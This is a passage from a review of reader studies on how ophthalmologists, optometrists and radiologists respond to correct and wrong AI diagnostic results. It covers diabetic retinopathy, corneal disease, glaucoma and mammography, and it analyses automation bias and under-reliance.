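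Sayres and Krause chose these cases to illustrate a benefit, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often it occurs. They are also the closest substitute for separate results on correct and incorrect AI grades, which the published accounts of this experiment don't report.

### An AI that was wrong a quarter of the time

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of AI errors in advance. Six ophthalmologists with a median of nine years' experience judged whether each photograph showed any DR, including mild disease. Each task used 60 photographs: 20 with no DR, 20 with mild DR and 20 with moderate DR. In each group of 20, the AI was right on 15 and wrong on five.

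Unlike Google's model, this one divides the photograph into many small overlapping squares and scores each for signs of DR. It bases its result on the average of those scores, so the highest-scoring squares come directly from the calculation rather than being reconstructed afterwards. During training, a penalty pushes most scores towards zero so only a few squares stand out. In one task, the ophthalmologists saw the AI's answer and its confidence. In another, they also saw up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring regions.

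| | Unaided | AI result | AI result and marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| No DR | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild DR | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate DR | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The figures for moderate DR can be calculated from the others because each grade made up a third of the images. Nearly all the benefit was in grading healthy eyes and mild disease. The boxes appear to have helped most with mild DR, where the only sign may be one or two red dots, but the difference between 61.7% and 73.3% could be due to chance.

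Djoumessi and colleagues found no significant change in readers' confidence, although accuracy rose by more than 14 points. In Google's study, both confidence and accuracy rose. Readers' confidence is evidently a poor guide to how much the AI has helped them.

The boxes also contained real lesions much more often than boxes from two older heatmap methods applied to a conventional network. When three ophthalmologists marked the lesions in 65 photographs, about 94% to 96% of the boxes contained one, depending on the calculation. For mild disease alone, 78% did. One of the older methods was integrated gradients, which Google used to make its heatmaps. Its lower precision is consistent with the trouble those heatmaps caused in healthy eyes.

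### Did the AI's mistakes do no harm?

Djoumessi and colleagues found that AI help clearly improved ophthalmologists' accuracy when the AI was right and had no detectable effect when it was wrong. They conclude that the model's errors did not harm the ophthalmologists' decisions, in contrast to earlier studies in other fields, where wrong AI results did harm. That would be good news for DR screening, but their experiment is too small to support so strong a conclusion.

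Each task contained only 15 images with a wrong AI result, which gave 90 readings across the six readers. If readers were right about half the time, the difference between two sets of 90 readings would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The true margin is wider, because the 90 readings come from the same 15 eyes and the same six people. A real ten-point fall in accuracy could easily have gone undetected.

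The AI may also have had few correct answers to overturn, because the ophthalmologists were less accurate on the images it got wrong, even when they read them unaided. If they were right in, say, 40% of those readings, the AI could have overturned only 36 correct answers. The paper reports significance tests for these images but does not state the ophthalmologists' accuracy in the text, so it is hard to judge how large an effect the data cannot rule out.

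The AI missed the disease in ten of the 15 images it got wrong and raised a false flag in the other five. The evidence on whether ophthalmologists will confirm a false flag is therefore very limited, with only five photographs and a total of 30 readings per task.

Three of the six readers co-wrote the paper and had marked lesions in photographs from the same test set. They knew what the software was for and probably had a good idea of where it went wrong. All six readers were also warned that some boxes might contain healthy tissue. An ordinary grader working through a routine queue is likely to be less alert.

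The mix of images also matters. Two thirds of the images showed DR, compared with about 30% in Google's sample. The model flagged only 2.3% of healthy eyes in the full test set, but a quarter of those in the reader study. It was also wrong in 10 of the 25 cases it graded "no DR". So many mistakes may have made readers more sceptical than they would be in a clinic, where they might read hundreds of images before seeing a mistake.

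The ophthalmologists may have checked the images less when the boxes were on screen. They decided faster than when they saw only the AI's answer, even on images that the AI had got wrong. They may instead have been faster because the boxes showed them the relevant spots. But when the AI misses a lesion, no box will mark it, and a faster reading leaves less time to find it.

### When a false flag marks a real lesion

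A disputed diagnosis can make a sensible decision look like an error. Djoumessi and colleagues examined this by showing two clinicians 30 photographs, with the boxes drawn in, that the model had flagged with confidence above 0.75 although the reference label was "no DR".

Some boxes contained findings unrelated to diabetes. In one photograph, the clinicians saw opacities or inflammatory cells in the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye. In another, one clinician suggested crystals in the vitreous and the other a recent steroid injection. More often, the boxes contained signs associated with DR, such as microaneurysms or exudates, which Djoumessi and colleagues describe as too few or too slight for a clinical diagnosis.

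That judgement is debatable. Noriega and colleagues count a single microaneurysm as mild DR, which would make a flag on such an eye correct and the label wrong. The two clinicians disagreed on this in two of the published examples, where one called the eye diseased and the other called it healthy because it had only one microaneurysm.

In another example, both clinicians saw microaneurysms and hard exudates. If they were right, the exudates made this moderate DR on the international scale, which most services would refer. But the reference label for the photograph was "no DR", so the flag counted as a confident false positive.

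As in the North East London evaluation, whether a flag is wrong depends on whether it is meant to signal any DR or only referable DR. A reader who misses a real microaneurysm and dismisses the flag could get credit for catching an AI error.

The five falsely flagged eyes in each task of the reader study came from the same test set, so some of them may have had real lesions too. This might also help explain why the ophthalmologists called 43% of the supposedly healthy eyes diseased when they graded without AI.

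The clinicians in this check saw the boxes before they gave an opinion, and a box around a faint red dot could have encouraged them to see a lesion there. The paper describes no comparison with boxes drawn on unflagged photographs, which would have shown how often the same clinicians found "lesions" in those. Judging by the test set's size and the model's specificity, it contained roughly 120 false positives, and the 30 checked were among the more confident. Less confident false flags may more often be plain errors. A confident flag on an apparently clear eye deserves a careful look before a service records it as false.

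### Doctors who are not eye specialists

Primary care doctors have more to gain from AI because they perform worse without it. In *Integrated image-based deep learning and language models for primary diabetes care*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested DeepDR-LLM, a system with two parts. One part grades retinal photographs and outlines lesions. The other is a language model that turns the findings and the patient's records into advice on managing diabetes.

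The reader experiment used only the part that grades images. Doctors looked for referable DR in sets of 500 eyes, half of them referable, with and without the AI. Their average accuracy rose from 81.0% to 92.3%. Among urban doctors reading photographs from standard cameras, the range of results changed as follows:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, lowest to highest doctor | 37.2% to 81.6% | 78.0% to 98.4% |
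| Specificity, lowest to highest doctor | 84.4% to 94.8% | 90.4% to 98.8% |
| Median time per eye | 14.7 s | 11.3 s |

Results for portable cameras and for rural doctors followed the same pattern. Without AI, one doctor missed more than 60% of the eyes that needed referral, so a tool like this could make a large difference in places with few ophthalmologists. But some of the gain may come from doctors remembering the images, because only a week separated the readings with and without AI. Li and colleagues acknowledge this may have been too short.

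They also tried the whole system, including the language model, in a clinic. Among patients with referable DR, 78% saw an ophthalmologist within two weeks when their doctor used the system, compared with 58% when their doctor did not. The study was not randomised, and the same doctors treated both groups. It also measured whether patients acted on a referral, not how well doctors judged the AI's result.

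In *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians*, Kim and Song (2025) tested two endocrinologists, a rheumatologist and a surgeon in South Korea. The four physicians read 500 photographs of normal eyes or eyes with any of five kinds of disease, including DR, first unaided and then with AI at least six weeks later. For DR, their average F1 score rose from 0.67 to 0.83. This score combines the share of diseased eyes a reader finds with the share of positive readings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

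Unusually, Kim and Song count how many of each doctor's readings changed for better or worse with AI. Across all diseases, 751 readings improved and 189 got worse, or about four improvements for each deterioration. The ratio was more than six to one for one doctor and little more than two to one for another.

These counts don't match the paper's accuracy figures. One doctor's net gain of 201 cases out of 500 would mean a rise in accuracy of about 40 percentage points, but the paper reports a rise of 21. The abstract also gives the overall improvement as 82.8% to 91.1%, while the results section gives 43.9% to 64.7%. Different scoring rules or exclusions may explain some of this. Until someone reconciles the figures, they support little more than the conclusion that most changes were improvements.

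### Comparing the readers with the AI alone

None of these studies publishes the full set of combinations needed to calculate over-reliance and under-reliance. A comparison with the AI's own accuracy still reveals something, because of a simple relation:

- readers' accuracy with AI − accuracy of the AI alone = share of readings in which they corrected the AI − share in which they rejected a correct result

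Readers who copy every AI result get the same score as the AI. A reader who scores lower must have rejected some correct results, and one who scores higher must have corrected some wrong ones.

Djoumessi's experiment is the best place to apply this, because its design fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% for every grade. Six readers and 20 images make 120 readings per grade, so pure copying would have given 90 right answers each time. The published percentages convert into these counts:

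| Reference grade | What readers saw | Right answers out of 120 | Readers must have rejected at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DR | AI result | 101 | 11 false flags |
| Mild DR | AI result | 74 | 16 correct flags |
| Moderate DR | AI result | 98 | 8 false "no DR" results |
| No DR | AI result and marked regions | 98 | 8 false flags |
| Mild DR | AI result and marked regions | 88 | 2 correct flags |
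| Moderate DR | AI result and marked regions | 97 | 7 false "no DR" results |

The breakdown by grade shows that the ophthalmologists did not simply copy the AI result, although their overall accuracy with it, 75.8%, looks very much like copying. They rejected at least 11 of the 30 false flags on healthy eyes and at least 16 of the 90 correct flags on eyes with mild disease.

Those 16 rejections are the clearest sign of under-reliance in any of these experiments. In each, the AI correctly reported DR and the ophthalmologist still answered "no DR". This happened in at least 18% of the readings where the AI correctly flagged mild disease. A few may have been slips by readers who would have found the lesion without the AI. But unaided readers missed more than half of the mild cases, so most of the 16 were probably real failures to use good advice. The minimum number of rejections fell to two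 when boxes showed readers where to look, although the true number could be higher in both tasks. Some reference labels may also be wrong, in which case the reader was right to reject the AI's finding.

Since referral usually starts at moderate disease, missing a mild case does less harm than these numbers might suggest. For moderate disease, the figures show no sign that graders failed to use correct AI flags, but they do not rule it out.

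Over-reliance is harder to find. The readers accepted at most 19 of the 30 false flags when they saw only the AI's result, and at most 22 when they also saw the boxes. These counts include cases where the reader would have called the eye diseased anyway, which could be a large share given how many healthy eyes the readers misjudged unaided. The significance tests on wrong AI results don't settle the question either, for the reasons already given.

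The heatmap results come closest to showing that AI led ophthalmologists into error, but they do not fit the usual definition of automation bias. In the Mexican experiment, the AI alone would have wrongly referred about 10 of every 100 non-referable eyes. Readers with the fuller display, which included the heatmap, wrongly referred 21. If the AI performed on those images as it did overall, readers must have overruled a correct "non-referable" in at least 11 of every 100. They may have done so because they believed the AI's heatmap.

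Strictly, the reader rejected correct advice, which is closer to under-reliance. But it may well be automation bias in a broader sense, since the reader could have trusted the machine's colouring more than their own view of the retina. A service that recorded only the AI's label and the final grade would see a disagreement and might praise the reader's independence.

When the Mexican readers saw only the AI's answer, they scored slightly below the AI on both measures. The general ophthalmologists in Google's study matched the model. Both results fit equally well with doctors accepting almost every AI answer or making good and bad corrections in similar numbers, so neither result can distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance.

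The retina specialists in Google's study outperformed the model, which they could not have done without correcting it. This is some evidence that they did not accept every AI grade. But they could still have relied on the model too much, because a specialist who corrects ten of its errors and accepts five others that they would have caught alone still outperforms it.

There is a similar hint in the primary care results, where one urban doctor missed 55 of 250 referable eyes and another, using the same AI, missed four of the same 250. The two doctors therefore disagreed on at least 51 eyes despite seeing the same AI results. Either the first doctor rejected correct flags or the second found disease that the AI had missed, but the published ranges are not detailed enough to tell which. The cause of the 189 worsened readings in South Korea is also unclear. Some of those doctors presumably gave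 up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but others may just have read the photograph differently the second time.

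## Do wrong AI results mislead clinicians reading other eye scans?

Wrong AI results can mislead eye clinicians, sometimes badly. The DR experiments contained too few AI errors to settle the question, but studies of other eye diseases have planted errors or chosen cases that the AI got wrong. Their findings are indirect evidence for DR, and they fit a wider pattern in medicine. In the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, incorrect AI advice made clinicians perform worse in nine of the ten studies that tested it.

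### False diagnoses of corneal disease

The clearest evidence concerns the cornea, the transparent front of the eye. In *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis*, Maehara, Ueno and colleagues (2025) asked 23 ophthalmologists to decide whether inflamed corneas had an infection or an immune reaction. The answer affects whether a doctor prescribes steroid drops, which can make an infection worse.

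The ophthalmologists judged 60 photographs unaided, then judged the same photographs with the output of a program called CorneAI. The program had classified all 60 correctly, but the researchers altered its output on 18 of them to show the wrong diagnosis. On those 18 photographs, accuracy fell sharply:

| Readers | Unaided | With wrong AI | Net share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 corneal specialists | 60.3% | 53.2% | 12% |
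| 7 other board-certified ophthalmologists | 58.7% | 30.2% | 49% |
| 9 residents | 53.1% | 32.7% | 38% |
| All 23 | 56.3% | 38.2% | 32% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is a minimum for the over-reliance rate. Some readers may have changed wrong answers to right ones, in which case the AI led readers to abandon more right answers than the net figure shows.

Each reader had already judged the same photographs without AI, so the drop in accuracy is good evidence that the wrong AI output misled them. Ordinary inconsistency would have changed answers in both directions, and practice would more likely have raised accuracy than lowered it.

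However, the readers were easy to sway because the researchers put the wrong output on photographs where the two diagnoses were hard to tell apart. With two possible answers, the readers' unaided accuracy of 56% was not far above guessing, so they were probably never very sure of many of the right answers they lost.

Readers' overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 75.2% to 75.9%. It rose from 83.3% to 92.1% on the 42 photographs where the AI output was correct, but this gain was offset by the loss on the 18 where it was wrong. If both effects stayed the same size, they would cancel out when the AI was wrong about one time in three. At the 86% accuracy that Maehara and colleagues cite for CorneAI in a clinical setting, readers' accuracy would rise by about five percentage points.

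### A simulated AI for glaucoma

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma*, Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues (2025) had 45 ophthalmologists grade 120 fundus photographs, the type of image used in DR screening. The ophthalmologists had 30 seconds to grade each photograph as showing no, mild, moderate or severe glaucoma. At least a week later, they graded the photographs again in a different order, this time with a simulated AI result on the screen. The researchers made 30% of these results wrong, always by one grade, and told the ophthalmologists that the system was capable of highly accurate assessments.

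| | Unaided, all photographs (estimated) | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | about 45% | 66.5% | 41.5% |
| Experts | about 51% | 62.3% | 52.7% |

In the study by Kashiwagi and colleagues, the AI's results influenced experts, though less than trainees. Their table shows a statistically significant difference between right and wrong AI results for experts when all photographs are taken together (P = 0.017). Kashiwagi and colleagues write that the difference was not significant, but that is true only within each of the four grades.

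Most of the 25-point gap for trainees probably reflects help from correct AI results rather than harm from wrong ones. The unaided figures in the table are estimates calculated from the published improvements between the two sessions. If the photographs with wrong results were about as hard as the rest, correct results raised trainees' accuracy by more than 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about three.

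The unaided session allows a more direct test because it included the photographs that later carried wrong results. Kashiwagi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sessions on those photographs. This doesn't rule out harm, since practice may have improved the second reading enough to hide it. A wrong result could also be partly useful, since a severe case labelled as moderate was still correctly identified as glaucoma.

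A false result on a healthy eye is the closest match to a false flag in screening. Trainees recognised 84.6% of healthy eyes when the AI result was correct, but only 51.5% when it was "mild glaucoma". Experts recognised 89.7% and 81.0%. Overall accuracy on healthy eyes did not change significantly between the sessions, which suggests that the false results lowered accuracy roughly as much as the correct ones raised it. However, the false results covered only nine healthy eyes, and some of those may have looked more suspicious than the others.

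### Ambiguous scans at Moorfields

Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) used real AI errors in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, unlike the corneal and glaucoma experiments, which used invented ones. Thirty optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London each read 30 OCT scans of the macula and chose the most likely of ten diagnoses. The AI first produced a segmentation, a colour overlay marking features such as fluid on each slice of the scan, and then used the segmentation to estimate the probability of each diagnosis.

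The optometrists read ten cases without AI, ten with the AI's diagnosis, and ten with both the diagnosis and the overlay. They agreed with the reference standard, an ophthalmologist's diagnosis from an in-person examination, in 81% of readings without AI, 75% with the AI's diagnosis, and 68% with both the diagnosis and the overlay.

| | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and overlay |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, reader gave the same wrong answer | 58 of 90 (64%) | 53 of 90 (59%) |
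| AI wrong, reader gave a different wrong answer | 7 of 90 (8%) | 7 of 90 (8%) |
| AI wrong, reader right | 25 of 90 (28%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| AI right, reader wrong | 11 of 210 (5%) | 36 of 210 (17%) |

Nobody read the same scan with and without AI, so these are not strictly over-reliance and under-reliance rates. The ten cases read without AI were matched by diagnosis and difficulty. Clinicians made 58 wrong readings in total on those cases, compared with 76 when the AI's diagnosis was on screen. The difference of 18 is a rough guide to the net harm.

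The overlay instead led readers to make 25 more errors on scans the AI had diagnosed correctly, while errors on scans the AI had misdiagnosed fell slightly. Readers were therefore rejecting correct diagnoses more often, and two cases suggest why.

One was a normal scan with a small bright area on its surface. The overlay coloured this area dark blue to mark an epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of tissue that can form on the retina, but the AI's overall diagnosis was "normal". Seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane. A matched scan had a very similar bright area but no overlay, and 29 of the 30 called it normal.

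The two AI outputs differed because the models had learned different thresholds for reporting a membrane. The people who labelled scans for the segmentation model had to mark any trace of one. The diagnostic model learned from clinicians' diagnoses, and clinicians usually mention a membrane only if it matters to the patient. A reader who didn't know this could reasonably take the blue patch as proof of disease.

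In the other case, the AI correctly diagnosed dry macular degeneration, a gradual loss of tissue at the centre of the retina, but the overlay also marked small pockets of possible fluid. Eleven optometrists instead diagnosed the wet form, in which abnormal vessels leak and the patient needs timely treatment. On the matched scan without an overlay, only one reader gave a diagnosis other than the dry form. Together, these two cases account for 16 of the 25 extra errors.

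Carmichael and colleagues found that the optometrists reported more trust in the AI when they saw the overlay, but agreed less with its diagnosis. They may have trusted the part of the display that seemed to show them evidence. If so, their error resembles the one that the fuller display may have caused in the Mexican DR experiment.

The experiment is weaker evidence that a wrong AI diagnosis alone does harm. Each display had only ten cases, so the 90 readings with a wrong diagnosis came from three scans. One unusually hard scan could shift a display's overall score by up to ten points, more than the difference between 81% and 75%. That difference barely reached statistical significance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out the three cases of epiretinal membrane.

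The researchers also chose difficult cases. A consultant judged half of them ambiguous from the scan. According to the methods section, the AI's output was ambiguous in 40% of cases and wrong in 20%. In the results section, the figure for wrong output is 30%, perhaps because the AI's leading diagnosis in some ambiguous cases also differed from the reference. Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge that even specialists might have accepted a membrane in the "normal" eye or wet disease in the "dry" one.

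### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Clinicians can follow wrong AI results and reject correct ones in the same session. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024) gave 87 optometrists the test results and clinical details of glaucoma patients and asked them to choose between referral within three months, referral within three to twelve months, and no referral for now. The optometrists were right in 51% of cases without AI and in 58% to 62% with it, depending on the display. The AI alone was right in 80%.

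Each optometrist saw five cases with each display, and the AI was wrong on one of the five. One display gave only the AI's recommendation. Another added the three factors that most influenced it, and a third showed a scorecard with points for each risk factor. The rates of agreement with correct advice below are calculated from the overall agreement rates.

| Display | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong |
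|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | about 71% | 77% |
| Recommendation and main factors | about 75% | 92% |
| Recommendation and scorecard | about 78% | 85% |

With every display, the optometrists agreed with the AI at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right. They rejected more than a fifth of its correct recommendations and accepted most of its wrong ones. Listing the main factors behind a recommendation significantly increased agreement with wrong advice, compared with showing the recommendation alone. An explanation can make a mistake more persuasive if the factors it lists are real signs of disease.

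The 77% to 92% are not rates of harm. Gomez and colleagues don't report how often unaided optometrists gave the same wrong answers on these cases, and only four cases in the experiment had a wrong recommendation. Three of those were counted as false alarms because the patient did not later have surgery, but an optometrist could have good reason to refer a patient urgently even if a specialist then decided against surgery.

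### Does experience protect against a wrong result?

Experience mattered in the corneal and glaucoma experiments, but Carmichael and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on diagnosis, even though the more experienced optometrists in their study were more confident and trusted the AI less.

One explanation is that the groups at Moorfields were too alike. All 30 were qualified optometrists at the same specialist hospital, and the researchers divided them by experience in its retina clinics. Kashiwagi and colleagues compared ophthalmologists in their first two years of training with specialists who had at least five years of experience, and the effect of experience is easier to detect when the gap is that large. The Moorfields cases may also have been too ambiguous for experience to help, since a reader can't catch an AI error if the scan doesn't show which diagnosis is right.

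The corneal study suggests that knowledge of the particular disease may matter more than years in ophthalmology. Board-certified ophthalmologists who did not specialise in the cornea had an average of 7.4 years' experience, compared with 2.9 for residents, but they lost at least as much accuracy when the AI was wrong. Only the corneal specialists largely maintained their accuracy. Maehara and colleagues conclude that the specialists were not misled, but this slightly overstates the evidence. The published percentages imply that the specialists' correct answers fell from 76 to 67 out of 126, and a study with seven specialists could easily miss a real effect of that size.

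Seniority also poorly predicts who benefits from correct advice. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) tested doctors before and after they saw a structured answer from a medical AI called AMIE. Fellows improved from 78% to 86% and consultants from 83% to 87%, while residents went from 90% to 89%. The residents started above AMIE's own 83%, so they had less to learn from it.

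### Newer work on the macula and premature babies

Recent studies of macular disease mostly report average benefits from real AI, without testing deliberate errors. In *AI Workflow, External Validation, and Development in Eye Disease Diagnosis* (2024), 23 of 24 clinicians graded age-related macular degeneration more accurately with AI. In *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy in Rare and Common Fundus Diseases* (2024), 19 ophthalmologists diagnosing a range of retinal diseases changed 407 answers after seeing suggestions from a model called RetiZero. Of these changes, 279 were from wrong to right. The other 128 include any changes from right to wrong, along with changes from one wrong answer to another.

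Li, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Annotator*, tested residents reading OCT scans for wet macular degeneration. When ten residents used a heatmap trained on where experts look, their accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.7%, which could be due to chance. In a later experiment, when eight residents also received a draft list of findings, their accuracy rose from 83.3% to 93.3%, which could also be due to chance.

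The residents usually formed their own impression before switching on the heatmap. They kept about 85% of the draft's findings and deleted the rest. The deletions show that they did some checking, but not whether they deleted the right findings. In an earlier test with four residents, the model sometimes suggested "hemorrhage", which was not on its approved list and which the researchers considered high-risk. These residents deleted the term 71% of the time, so it sometimes stayed in the notes.

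No one seems to have run a comparable experiment with wrong AI results for retinopathy of prematurity, an abnormal growth of retinal vessels in babies born early. *Deep Learning Algorithms for the Diagnosis and Staging of Retinopathy of Prematurity* pooled ten studies of algorithms and found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97.4%. Those figures measure the software alone, not what a doctor would do when it was wrong.

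### What carries over to diabetic retinopathy

The finding most likely to apply to DR is that wrong AI results mislead clinicians most when the image leaves them unsure. Many DR images do this, including blurred photographs and those on the border between two grades. The finding about overlays probably applies too, because a coloured patch on a fundus photograph can also mark something real but unimportant.

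The effect sizes from studies of other eye scans cannot be applied directly to DR grading. A DR grader looks for the same few lesions every working day and can often check a flag by finding the exudate or haemorrhage that caused it. Wrong AI results may therefore mislead DR graders less than they mislead general ophthalmologists judging an unfamiliar corneal disease. But corneal specialists have far more medical training than most screening graders. Djoumessi and colleagues found no detectable harm from wrong AI results in DR, but their experiment was too small to rule it out.

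The proportion of wrong results also differs. When Maehara and colleagues piloted their experiment with half of the AI's output wrong, the two researchers who took the test stopped trusting the AI altogether, so the team used 30% instead. In the North East London evaluation, more than half of each system's flags were for patients without referable DR. A grader who reviews flagged images could therefore see wrong flags more often than the readers in any of these experiments saw wrong results, and may be more likely to dismiss a true flag than to accept a false one.

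## What do studies of radiologists show?

Radiologists follow wrong AI results and also fail to use correct ones, sometimes in the same session. The evidence comes from mammograms, chest X-rays and lung CT scans, so it applies only indirectly to diabetic retinopathy (DR). But it includes eye-tracking, an experiment with more than 200 specialists, and records from years of routine use, all of which DR research lacks.

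### How these images compare with retinal photographs

Breast screening is the closest match to DR screening. In both, readers work quickly through images of people who mostly have no symptoms, looking for small signs of disease. In one British experiment, readers typically took 25 to 34 seconds per mammogram case. The ophthalmologists in Djoumessi's DR experiment took 12 to 16 seconds per photograph, which would be about a minute for the four photographs that an English grader sees. Chest X-rays are less similar, because the patients are often ill and the radiologist must consider many possible diseases.

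The biggest difference between breast and retinal screening is how common the disease is. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial in which standard reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. In the North East London evaluation, about 125 of every 1,000 patients had referable DR. A breast reader therefore has more reason to assume that an unmarked image is clear, and may be more likely to miss a cancer that the AI also missed.

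Overlapping tissue can hide a breast tumour, while exudates and larger haemorrhages usually stand out against the retina, so a DR grader can probably check more AI flags by eye than a breast reader. A single microaneurysm is still easy to overlook, though.

DR screening may be more vulnerable to mistakes in using AI because it relies more on single readers. Standard screening in the Swedish trial used two readers, so one could catch what the other missed. In England's DR programme, most image sets that the primary grader marks clear are not checked by a second grader. The radiology experiments tested readers working alone, which is closer to how those sets are graded.

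### When the AI overlooks a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI product. Lunit marked every region it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something in 14 women who had no cancer. It correctly marked a cancer in 26 cases and correctly marked nothing in six.

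| Cases | Measure | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy women the AI marked | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

The typical reader found about ten of the 14 cancers that the AI missed when working unaided, but only five or six with the AI. This net drop of about 45% is similar to the one among non-specialist ophthalmologists in the corneal experiment. Earlier studies of eye scans hardly tested for such errors of omission.

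The eye-tracking suggests that readers searched these images slightly less, making 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second instead of 0.47. Accounts differ on whether the pauses also became shorter. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds on the missed cancers. The researchers' own abstract and Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) instead report this change for the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked. The abstract is the more reliable source, so the evidence suggests only that readers paused less often on the missed cancers.

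The change is also small, about 13 pauses instead of 14 over a 30-second reading. One fewer pause seems unlikely to explain the loss of four or five cancers out of 14. Some readers probably saw the tumour and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it.

In a separate Dutch study, radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas the AI flagged and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This saves time when the flag is in the right place, but leaves less attention for a cancer elsewhere.

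### Why false marks did not cause more false alarms

Taib's readers did better with the AI than without it on healthy women whose mammograms it had wrongly marked. The typical reader correctly cleared three of these 14 women unaided and five or six with the AI. On one normal mammogram, the AI marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, even though the software displayed them as warnings.

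Hall concludes that radiologists' scepticism towards positive flags is reasonably well judged. That seems generous, since the typical reader still wrongly recalled more than half of these women. Readers were also suspicious of most of these women before seeing any AI result, so the AI had few correct "clear" readings to overturn.

In the second round, readers recalled fewer women with cancer and fewer without it. Since the unaided round always came first, another possible explanation is that readers became more reluctant to recall anyone. Hall reports that correct AI results left readers' eye movements unchanged, which suggests the wrong results had some effect of their own. A better test would be whether readers also recalled fewer of the 26 women whose cancers the AI had marked correctly.

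The experiment cannot predict what would happen in a screening service because it was small, the AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases, and the readers had little experience of using it. In the MASAI trial, which randomised nearly 106,000 women, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI-supported reading and 73.8% with standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Readers may still have missed some cancers because the AI missed them, but AI-supported reading found more cancers overall.

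### Wrong suggestions and experience

The best-known earlier experiment was published in 2023 by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps decide what care the patient needs next. Suggestions from a simulated AI were all correct on the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

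| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists combines the help they got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and neither RSNA nor Sánchez describes any unaided reading that would separate the two. If these radiologists would have been right 50% of the time without AI, the help and the harm were each about 30 points, but if they would have been right 70% of the time, the help was about 10 points and the harm about 50. Without unaided readings, nobody can calculate an over-reliance rate from this experiment.

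The effect of experience is clearer. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so they differed almost entirely on the readings where it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists may have resisted wrong suggestions better, or they may have been more accurate even without a suggestion.

The table also suggests that the same radiologists who followed many wrong suggestions relied too little on right ones. When the suggestion was right, they still chose a wrong category in about 18% to 20% of readings. Some of these may be slips or borderline cases, because neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart.

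Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. A DR service that replaced its AI with a human first grader might therefore still have the problem.

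### An accurate AI that did not help

Under-reliance is harder to notice than over-reliance because readers give the answer they would have given anyway. The most detailed study of it is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a revision of a working paper first released in 2023.

In one study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients. For each possible abnormality, they gave the probability that it was present, then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Each radiologist worked under four conditions, with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The reference standard was the average judgement of five chest specialists.

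In the main analysis, which covers two broad kinds of abnormality, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although it saw only the X-ray. Showing its predictions to the radiologists reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, so they clearly took some account of them. But their estimates came no closer on average to the reference standard. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

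### Measuring the weight given to AI

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. If the AI's result is independent of the reader's own evidence, the ideal reader multiplies their own odds that the patient has the abnormality by the strength of the AI's evidence. This strength is how many times as often the AI's score occurs in patients with the abnormality as in patients without it.

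Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model gives each part a weight:

- log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(reader's own odds)

The ideal reader has b = 1 and d = 1. If b is larger than d, the reader gives the AI too much weight relative to their own judgement, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation bias. They call the opposite case, where b is smaller than d, automation neglect.

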